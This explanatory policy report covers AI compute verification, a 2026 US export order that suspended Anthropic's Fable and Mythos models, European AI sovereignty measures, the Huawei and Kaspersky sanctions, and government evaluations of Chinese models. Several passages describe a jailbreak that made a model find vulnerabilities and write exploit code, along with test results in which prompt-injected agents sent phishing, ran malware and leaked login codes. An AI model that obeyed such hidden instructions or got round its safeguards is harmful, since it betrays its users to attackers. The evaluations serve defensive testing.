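Repeated training never matches the original exactly because of rounding, so inspectors have to accept small differences. These differences are likely to grow if inspectors use Nvidia chips to repeat training that a developer did on Huawei's Ascend. Using Ascend chips would work better, but American inspectors would currently have to do so despite their own government's warning against it.

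Rounding may be easier to handle when checking inference. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues compare a model's output with what a trusted copy produces from the same random seed. Their method could tell a model compressed to four bits from the original almost without error within 300 tokens. Inspectors could use a similar method to confirm that a data centre is answering users as it claims, which would limit how much of its capacity could secretly go to training.

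Another approach is to monitor the cables between chips, since large-scale training needs much more communication than inference. A device that measures or limits this traffic can help show that a building isn't being used for large-scale training. This is becoming less reliable, however, as developers learn to train with much less communication.

Seals and tamper-evident cases can reveal whether somebody has opened a server or monitoring device since the last inspection. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building, but they need tips or intelligence to find an undeclared one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues combine many of these ideas into six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers.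 They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that much of the equipment still needs to be built and tested against serious attacks.

### How refusing foreign chips gets in the way

Security features inside the chip look like the cheapest layer of verification, because they need no extra equipment and few visits. But refusing foreign chips weakens this layer more than any other. When Beijing keeps Nvidia chips out, Chinese companies install more Ascend chips, so any logging or location feature that Nvidia builds covers a smaller share of China's computing power. U.S. limits on chip sales to China have the same effect.

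Replacing Nvidia's feature with one from Huawei wouldn't solve this. The inspecting country needs to believe that a device's reports are accurate, and the inspected country needs to believe that the device isn't being used to steal secrets or sabotage the data centre. China could trust that a Huawei log wasn't a means of spying, but the United States would suspect Huawei of forging it. If the log came from Nvidia, the United States could trust its accuracy, but China would suspect spying. On this argument, the two countries could sign an agreement to limit training and have no monitoring device that both would accept.

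The H20 episode partly supports the argument. China's regulator summoned the manufacturer over a proposal for a fairly modest feature aimed at smugglers. Chinese officials would presumably be even more suspicious of a feature that reported what a chip was computing. But Washington proposed the feature to enforce export controls against China and offered nothing in return. China might be more receptive to a device negotiated as part of an agreement that bound both sides, though nobody has tried this.

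### Checks that don't depend on either side's chips

One reply is to move the monitoring out of the AI chip and into a separate, much simpler device that both sides design. A monitor on a network cable doesn't need the newest manufacturing technology, so engineers could publish its design and build it with older, larger circuits that either side can examine under a microscope. To guard against doctored copies, the two governments could make a hundred monitors, let each side choose some at random to take home and dismantle, and install the rest. Britain and Norway took a similar approach for a nuclear disarmament exercise, jointly developing a device to let inspectors confirm a measurement without seeing the secret data behind it.

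The two sides can also check an agreement without trusting the chips in the data centre. Inspectors can repeat parts of a training run on a small set of computers that both governments have examined and keep under joint seal. If the developer's record of the run is false, the repeated results won't match it. No developer would let its parameters leave the country, so these computers would have to be in the host country, with no outside connection. This approach doesn't detect undeclared runs, and the sealed computers must include both Nvidia and Ascend chips, which each government currently makes difficult.

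Or each government could count its own chips and let the other check the count, much as states account for their own nuclear material and admit inspectors to verify it. China would register its Ascend chips and the United States its Nvidia chips, and inspectors would make random visits at short notice, of the kind Rehman wants. Neither country would have to use a foreign chip. This would need far more staff than the tracking bill. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would require ten people, working mostly on rules, licences and reports, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

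Smuggled chips complicate any such count. According to Faisal, Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Companies that hold such chips have good reason to hide them from foreign inspectors and perhaps from Beijing, so even an honest Chinese declaration could omit more than the few thousand chips a large training run needs. The tracking bill could help even if China never allows in another Nvidia chip, because a list of exported chips that have stopped responding to location checks in Malaysia or Singapore would give inspectors an estimate of how many to look for.

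Of these replies, the shared monitor seems the most promising for confirming what chips do, and national registers for counting them. Refusing foreign chips makes both slower and more expensive than a feature inside every chip, but both remain possible. The devices Baker and colleagues describe mostly don't exist yet, which is a more immediate obstacle. American and Chinese researchers could start on prototypes without buying each other's AI chips, since a cable monitor can be built and tested against attacks on ordinary network equipment.

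## Limits on foreign use of American models, and Europe's response

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, the general version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later Anthropic switched both off in response to a US government order.

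### What the Commerce Department ordered

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer the two models, or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter made no exception for allied countries.

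The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit one. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

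On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

The two sides had reached a settlement. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models, as well as computing power to test them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick also listed a commitment to report malicious activity and kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises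 or circumstances changed.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep American goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

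It is less clear whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Paris sends Fable a prompt. The user receives text, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner as an export even when it happens inside the United States, but that a chatbot user sees neither. The Commerce Department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

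Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which could give away some of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

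### The American case for the order

Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so anyone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards could get hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The US government feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence would do this. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the reported flaw (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

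The danger was real in principle, but the evidence that this bypass posed it looks weak. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also says that the government's testers at CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. More than 60 American cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the control, according to The Stack.

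Nationality was also a poor way to sort users. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a Russian spy, and a spy can use a stolen American account. Commerce could use export law at once, but a power to recall unsafe models from everyone would probably have needed a new statute. Anthropic says it supports such a power, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

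The order also conflicted with Washington's trade policy. In July 2025 President Trump created a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to models and applications, so that other countries would build on American technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that the order may instead have pushed foreign leaders and companies to evaluate Chinese open models, which American regulators cannot switch off. Governments choosing an American model now have to consider that Washington could withdraw it at short notice.

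Nobody has shown how much the order reduced sales. More restrictions followed it, though buyers might reasonably have forgotten a single mistake. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported in August that the government was deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted-access programmes, although the White House called participation voluntary.

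### The older barriers around China

The June order made little difference to ordinary users in China, because other rules already kept American models out.

Since August 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules require services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and to check that the model refuses at least 95 percent of a set it should refuse. It also requires companies building on another developer's model to choose a registered one. No major American chatbot is known to have registered. The rules don't name the United States, but an American company would have to accept Chinese censorship to comply.

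This licensing system covers only services offered to the public, so a Chinese university can study an American open-weight model on its own computers without registering it.

American companies exclude Chinese users as well. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China to its API in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from China and other unsupported places, wherever those companies operate, including, for example, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic cited the same worry about Chinese law that led to the Australian and Czech bans on DeepSeek, and added that such companies could use its models to improve their own.

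Even without any US restrictions, Anthropic's terms would exclude Chinese companies, and its chatbot would need a license from Beijing. Washington's June order therefore mostly affected people these barriers had never excluded, including Americans and citizens of allied countries.

Beijing may soon restrict access to its models too. In October 2026 it proposed limiting exports of certain advanced Chinese models, though the proposal is not yet known to have become law. Such a rule could stop a laboratory from publishing its next model's weights.

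### How withholding leads to refusal

Suppose a hospital network expects to lose €2 million each time it is cut off from its AI supplier for three weeks, and a European alternative costs €500,000 more per year. Buying European makes financial sense if the managers expect more than one cut-off every four years. Before June 2026, most would have put the risk far lower. A single cut-off can change that estimate, even if it ends quickly. A buyer that has paid to retrain its staff and rewrite its software may not switch back once the foreign supplier is available again.

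Something similar happened with office software. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, but that October the court decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German open-source package, apparently because it feared losing access.

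After the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it showed that the EU needed its own AI, according to Sobhan. The European Commission had already published Europe's main legislative proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The order can't have caused the proposal, though it gave supporters a good example.

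Europe's measures differ a lot in legal force:

| Measure | Date | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Applies since September 2025 | Law | Cloud companies must help customers switch and guard certain data against unlawful foreign access |
| Schleswig-Holstein's email move | Completed October 2025 | Decision by a German state | More than 40,000 mailboxes leave Microsoft |
| Commission cloud tender | October 2025 | Purchase by the Commission itself | Up to €180 million, with bidders scored on sovereignty |
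| French video calls | January 2026 | Government decision | State bodies to replace Zoom and Teams with a French tool by 2027 |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | 3 June 2026 | Proposal | Sovereignty levels and preferences in public purchasing |
| Seven AI "gigafactories" | November 2026 | Plan cited in Dublin | About €30 billion for large computing centres |
| Technological sovereignty | November 2026 | Estimate of need cited in Dublin | At least €500 billion |

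The national decisions so far mostly concern software for email, documents and video calls, not AI models. They still affect AI use, because American companies increasingly build AI assistants into their office programs, and an administration that drops the programs loses the assistants too.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave the two investment figures at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Xinhua reported. The planned centres would cost about 6 percent of the total she said Europe needed. The EU has not adopted either figure as a budget. The spending would also not guarantee independence, since computing centres of this size currently depend on American chips.

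### The Commission's purchasing proposal

Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree to the Cloud and AI Development Act (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026). The act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), but its provisions on public purchasing are more disputed.

Member states would have to assess sovereignty risks before buying cloud services for critical public functions, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. They would match each purchase to one of four levels, which Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes:

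1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The supplier has shown that it is independent of non-EU countries.
3. The supplier also meets rules on European ownership, control and staff.
4. The buyer can see and control the whole supply chain, with no foreign interference.

The first level would not have protected buyers in June. Lutnick's letter applied to Anthropic's models and to foreign users, so it would have covered a copy of Fable running in a Frankfurt data centre. The second level comes closer to solving the problem, but a fully independent European cloud company could still offer an American model that its developer has to withdraw. The law will therefore protect buyers from a repeat only if its test of independence covers the model as well as the company hosting it.

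The proposal also includes a preference margin in public procurement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a Regulation establishing a framework of measures*. The margin would be milder than an exclusion, since a foreign supplier could still win with a sufficiently better offer. At the highest levels, though, the ownership and control rules would exclude most American companies in practice.

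Large American technology companies have criticised the proposal. Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, complains that the text uses "sovereignty" repeatedly but never defines it, and European buyers may agree. A hospital that wants to avoid a sudden cut-off needs a different contract from a defence ministry that fears spying, but a single scale of levels may push both to buy the same thing.

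### Mistral, Chinese weights or guaranteed access

A European government that wants to depend less on Washington can buy a domestic model, run a Chinese one itself or seek a firmer promise of access to American ones.

Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, is the leading domestic supplier. The French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with it in January 2026. Buying from Mistral makes oversight easier, because European regulators can question the company, fine it and compel it to fix faults. No American official can order Mistral to shut out French users. However, its models are weaker than the best American ones. The gap matters little for summarising letters but a lot for cyber defence, where a ministry may face attackers using a stronger model than its own.

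Chinese open-weight models cost little, and a government that has downloaded one can't suddenly lose access to it. They also give government testers more access than most American developers do. With the weights, testers can remove the model's trained refusals to measure the worst it could do, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version, and look inside the model while it runs. But the government has to replace the protection that a developer normally provides. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers alongside its model on its own servers and has staff who watch for patterns of misuse. A ministry that downloads Kimi gets neither, and it still risks hidden triggers in the model and Beijing withholding the next version.

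A contract for guaranteed access would let Europe keep the strongest models and the developer's safeguards, but it would bind the company, not the US government. Anthropic cut off paying customers in June, and a court would be very unlikely to order a company to break an export control. Holding a copy of the weights in Europe would help more, because the US government could not simply disconnect it. But sending the weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a prompt, so the US government would have firmer legal grounds to forbid it.

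Lobbying Washington has worked better than relying on contracts. Downing Street sought a British exemption within days of the June order, according to Ingham's *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (2026). A treaty or formal exemption for named allies would be more durable than lobbying or contracts, but the terms Lutnick set in June bound only Anthropic and promised foreign governments nothing.

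A domestic model is probably the safest choice for routine office work, since little is lost if it is a year behind. Chinese model weights are most useful in a sealed laboratory. Even with both, a government's testers still need access to the strongest American models to find out what those models can do.

### What a government loses when its testers are shut out

The work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why access to American models is useful. In April 2026 it tested an early version of Mythos on a simulated 32-step network attack. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials therefore had test results to warn them about a new kind of attacker. AISI also helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before its launch.

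AISI then lost some of its pre-launch access to American models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, though comparable American organisations did get access, according to TNW, citing the *Financial Times*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back Claude Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models until American authorities had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

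The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credits the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher also blames the White House for the missing Mythos 5.1 tests, but that cause is less certain because Anthropic gave no reason and the request Kelly describes concerned models launched three weeks later.

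Testing after release is a poor substitute for testing before it. If a developer offers a model only to approved partners, as with Mythos, outsiders can't test it. If the developer offers it publicly, testers can see what the safeguards allow but not what the model could do without them. A government needs to know that if it expects the weights to be stolen. The model is also already in use by the time testers report a flaw.

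A government without access could rely on American results, but it may not see them. The executive order of 2 June set up a classified test for dangerous cyber abilities. The Asia Society notes that officials reportedly told CAISI that month to pause publication of its evaluations. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July shows that any pause was partial or short. Even a published score leaves out much of what testers learn by working with a model, such as which warning signs defenders should look for.

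The limits also deprive the United States of foreign help in testing its models. TNW reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says Britain's AISI has more overall capacity than the American CAISI. The June order was a response to a jailbreak, but as written, it barred British government testers and Anthropic's own foreign staff, who might have found the next one.

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wants governments to make independent testing compulsory, because an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission demand access to some models in order to evaluate them, but this works only if the developer is free to comply. Had the Commission demanded access to Fable in mid-June, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to provide it. In practice the Europeans have had to negotiate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency,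 began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, by which time Mythos 5.1 was already out.

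## How the Huawei ban affected standards work and incident response

Most restrictions on foreign AI are less than two years old, too recent to show how they affect technical cooperation. The American measures against Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment as well as AI chips, go back further. In August 2018 Congress passed a procurement exclusion, a law barring federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. This second measure, a form of withholding, was the one that disrupted engineers' meetings.

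### When a conversation is an export

In standards bodies, engineers from competing companies explain their proposals to each other and agree on technical rules, such as how a phone connects to a network. American export law covers technology as well as goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) notes that technology can take the form of "written or oral communication". An American who described a design to a Huawei engineer might therefore be exporting it without a licence.

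IEEE, the engineering society that writes the Wi-Fi standard, is incorporated in New York. IEEE (2019) warned its members that even an email could break the rules in any country and that penalties included prison. But the law exempts published information, and it treats a meeting as public if any qualified person can attend at a reasonable price and take notes. Open standards meetings were therefore probably allowed, but it was unclear whether members could hold closed meetings or share unpublished papers.

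In guidance dated 24 May 2019, IEEE let Huawei staff attend open standards meetings but barred them from closed technical discussions and from reviewing papers IEEE had not yet accepted. If a closed meeting covered both technical and administrative business, the chair could exclude them from the whole meeting. IEEE also ruled out giving them small gifts sent from the United States.

Chinese scientists protested, and on 2 June IEEE let Huawei staff review and edit papers again. The South China Morning Post reports that the US government had told IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publishing. IEEE had come to understand the same regulations differently in those nine days. Huawei staff still could not join closed technical discussions.

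The Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, also dropped Huawei in May 2019 and readmitted it within days, according to Android Authority's *HUAWEI pushed out of Wi-Fi Alliance* (2019).

### American companies hold back

In a temporary licence published on 22 May 2019, the Commerce Department explicitly allowed standards engineers to work with Huawei, but only on 5G, the mobile network standard. In August the department deleted this permission, saying that existing rules already allowed such work. It posted an advisory opinion about those rules on its website, then withdrew the opinion the following June.

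This left each organisation to interpret the law for itself. According to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove's *Department of Commerce Announces Safe Harbor for Huawei Participation in Standards Development* (2020), some standards bodies decided that they were complying and continued to include Huawei. Some of their American members disagreed and "self-isolated". These more cautious competitors lost their influence over 5G, while Huawei remained influential.

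The Commerce Department later accepted much of this account. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), its export-control office, wrote that American companies had "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies", partly because other blacklisted companies were taking part. It added that standards bodies had come to see the United States as a less attractive place to meet.

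An agency has little reason to exaggerate the harm done by its own rules, which makes this admission more credible. But the agency relied heavily on comments from companies and associations that wanted looser rules. It didn't report how many companies stayed away or estimate how many proposals were lost as a result, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Some in Congress worried instead that Huawei kept too much access. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) accuses Huawei of using its American affiliate, Futurewei, as a proxy. In 2020 Huawei disappeared from the membership list of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports open internet standards, and Futurewei joined. By 2022 Futurewei had a seat on the society's board. The blacklist named only Huawei's foreign affiliates, and IEEE's guidance did not restrict employees of an unlisted subsidiary in groups where people take part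 as individuals. If the committee is right, the blacklist discouraged law-abiding Americans from talking but still let Huawei take part through Futurewei.

### Three attempts at a repair

The Commerce Department needed three rules to fix the problem for standards work:

| Rule | Whom Americans could share with | What they could share | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and 114 listed affiliates | Low-level technology, to help write or revise a standard in a recognised standards organisation | Other blacklisted companies; software |
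| September 2022 | Companies listed under the blacklist's main provision | Also software and some encryption technology, if the standard was meant for publication | Companies listed under other provisions, more than 400 of them added since June 2020 |
| July 2024 | Anyone, as far as export controls are concerned | The same items, now also for applying a published standard or checking products against it | More sensitive technology; exchanges unrelated to a published or planned standard |

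"Low-level" here means technology that export law either doesn't list individually or controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) justified the first exception as a way to get American proposals "fully considered" in bodies where Huawei was active, not as a concession to Huawei.

The 2020 exception failed to reassure companies because it covered Huawei but not other blacklisted companies. Standards bodies often don't record their participants' employers, so an American engineer might not know whether one of those other companies was listening. Most of the 22 comments on the rule said that the uncertainty remained. Even after the 2022 extension, one organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a blacklisted company might attend.

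The 2024 rule solved this by lifting export controls on low-level technology shared to support a published or planned standard, regardless of who receives it. The Bureau gave aviation as an example. American and Russian officials both take part in the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide safety standards, and the Bureau did not want export rules to drive the Americans out.

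The gap in standards work with Huawei lasted 13 months, though a specific permission covered 5G for the first three. The gap for work alongside all other restricted companies was not fully closed until July 2024, more than five years after Huawei was listed. Boeing welcomed the change, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), but one trade group wanted the department to treat standards work as generously as fundamental research.

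### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is a network where people who handle cyberattacks at companies and governments find each other and exchange warnings. It was founded in 1990 after a computer worm attack, and in July 2020 it had more than 530 member teams in 96 countries.

FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019. It said in a statement, quoted in Fierce Telecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*, that it regretted the suspension but had to comply with changing US export rules. China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, says a memo to members attributed the decision to legal advice after the August rule changes. FIRST's 2019–2020 annual report says export restrictions and sanctions had forced it to suspend "teams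 in good standing".

IEEE could readmit Huawei's reviewers because it publishes the papers they review. FIRST couldn't use the same exemption for public information because its members share details of security flaws privately, to avoid helping attackers before the flaws are fixed. The problem was Huawei's listing, not its nationality. When TechNode (2019) reported the suspension, it still named the Chinese company Alibaba among FIRST's members.

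Huawei seems never to have returned to FIRST. TF-CSIRT, a European network that keeps a directory of response teams, lists Huawei's team as not a member of FIRST since 2 September 2019, in an entry last changed in November 2025. TF-CSIRT also declined to accredit the team in 2020 and 2024. The directory does not include reasons, so American law may not explain those decisions. Huawei's team has been a full member of AfricaCERT and OIC-CERT, which link response teams in African and Islamic countries, since January 2021.

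FIRST kept growing, to 830 teams in 113 countries by December 2025 (Knowles, 2025, *Zyxel joins FIRST, boosting global product security role*). No public account describes an attack that did more damage because Huawei was outside the network, and anyone can still email Huawei's security team. But the two sides lost a trusted private channel, which matters most when a flaw affects many companies' products at once.

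The standards exceptions did little for incident response. One organisation told the Commerce Department that restrictions on sharing outside standards work had kept it from getting urgent information about cyber incidents. The department responded by widening the standards exception, but a warning about an attack in progress usually doesn't involve writing or applying a standard.

A separate exception, created in 2022, allows exports of cybersecurity tools and information for disclosing flaws and responding to incidents, as Export Compliance Manager's *The convergence of cybersecurity and export control/sanctions enforcement* (2023) explains. But such exceptions don't apply to a blacklisted company unless its own entry on the list allows them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the 2022 exception also excludes most government recipients in a group of countries that includes China.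 It makes an allowance for some national response teams, but not China's.

### Kaspersky and the flow of threat information

Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, is a useful comparison because the purchasing ban came years before the limits on contact. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products in September 2017. More than four years later, the Kaspersky team that handles attacks on industrial systems was still a member of FIRST.

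That ended when FIRST temporarily suspended the team in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2022) objected that the decision undermined trust among experts. The timing suggests that the war, not the purchasing ban, caused the suspension.

In June 2024 the Commerce Department went much further and barred Kaspersky from new business with Americans starting 20 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS "Final Determination" Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products* (2024). The ban exempted purely informational services, including Kaspersky's threat reports. Some exchange continued. In March 2025 Google fixed a Chrome flaw that attackers were already using and credited two Kaspersky researchers with reporting it.

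But the Commerce Department had also put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List in June 2024. Export controls restrict what Americans send out, so Google can receive a report from Kaspersky without exporting anything, but an engineer who replies with unpublished technical details may need a licence. American sanctions law creates a similar doubt. In a joint letter, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and others asked the Treasury to confirm that people in heavily sanctioned places may report software flaws.

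### How much of this applies to AI

In both cases, cooperation suffered mainly because people doubted whether contact with Huawei was legal. IEEE and FIRST blamed export rules, not the law against buying Huawei equipment. The timing mostly supports them, since that law was already nine months old when Huawei lost its first memberships. The timing is less clear for FIRST, which acted shortly after the law's first provisions took effect in August 2019.

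On this reasoning, the order removing DeepSeek from federal systems should do little harm to ordinary technical contact, because it resembles the 2017 directive against Kaspersky and American officials held off blacklisting DeepSeek in June 2026. Government testers may still need an exception to run its models. The Commerce Department has blacklisted other Chinese AI organisations, including the developer Zhipu AI in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that March. An American researcher can read their published work, but privately sending them unpublished test methods raises the same question that FIRST faced.

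Government testing removes some of the doubt about what export rules allow. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security are both part of the Commerce Department, so CAISI can ask the bureau what the rules mean, whereas IEEE had to guess and then wait for an answer. But officials who can authorise contact can also forbid it for political reasons, and a private developer that joins a test still needs its own lawyers' approval.

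The standards exception would help AI testers less than it helps telecoms engineers. It allows some private exchanges. The 2024 rule seems to cover plugfests, confidential sessions where equipment makers connect their products to find out why they don't work together, if the sessions apply a published standard. Two laboratories could perhaps compare results privately in the same way, but they would first need a published or planned standard for the test, and common standards for AI testing are still at an early stage. A test of whether a model can write working attack code might also involve technology too sensitive for the exception.

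There would also be less commercial pressure to repair the damage to AI safety cooperation. A phone maker that misses a 5G meeting may make a product that works badly on other companies' networks. Of the 22 comments on the 2020 rule, 18 came from associations and industry organisations, including standards bodies. An AI developer can sell its model without comparing safety tests with a Chinese rival, so fewer companies would lobby for an exception. If the Commerce Department blacklists another AI developer, it could avoid another five-year repair by writing the exception into the same rule. The exception would need to protect defined activities, such as warning of a dangerous flaw or repeating a safety test, regardless of which companies take part.

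## Testing each other's models

Governments test foreign AI models even while they refuse to use them. On 30 September 2025, eight months after the first bans on DeepSeek, CAISI published a large evaluation of the company's models. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told CAISI to study the leading Chinese models.

### CAISI's results for DeepSeek

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cybersecurity tasks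 than the best DeepSeek model.

In the hijacking test, each model worked as an agent that could take actions such as sending email. The tester counted how often the agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in material it read while doing a job for its user. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the older R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, against 4 percent for the American models.

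CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them and the American models with 8 percent.

The third test measured how often models repeated Chinese state narratives. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and counted inaccurate or misleading claims that matched the Chinese Communist Party's line. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did. The difference is less striking in absolute terms. Ticong reports that V3.1 followed the party line in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

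The hijacking result is probably the most important of the three for a government office, but only if the office lets the model take actions, for example by giving it access to a mailbox.

### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI went on to test models from other Chinese developers:

| Published | Model | Capability | Safeguards and narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release, behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | Matched about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English |
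| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models | No results published |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (with Britain's AISI) | Well below the best American models at cyberattacks | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

The Kimi K2 figures come from a larger set of questions than the DeepSeek ones, so CAISI warns against comparing them directly.

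Some of the weaknesses that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models in 2025 were much less severe in GLM-5.2. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), publicly available hijacking attacks never worked on the model. An automated system that searched for attacks tailored to GLM-5.2 succeeded sooner than it did against the closed American models, but later than against the other open-weight models. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

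The finding on cost also reversed. In 2025, GPT-5-mini did comparable work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model, but CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

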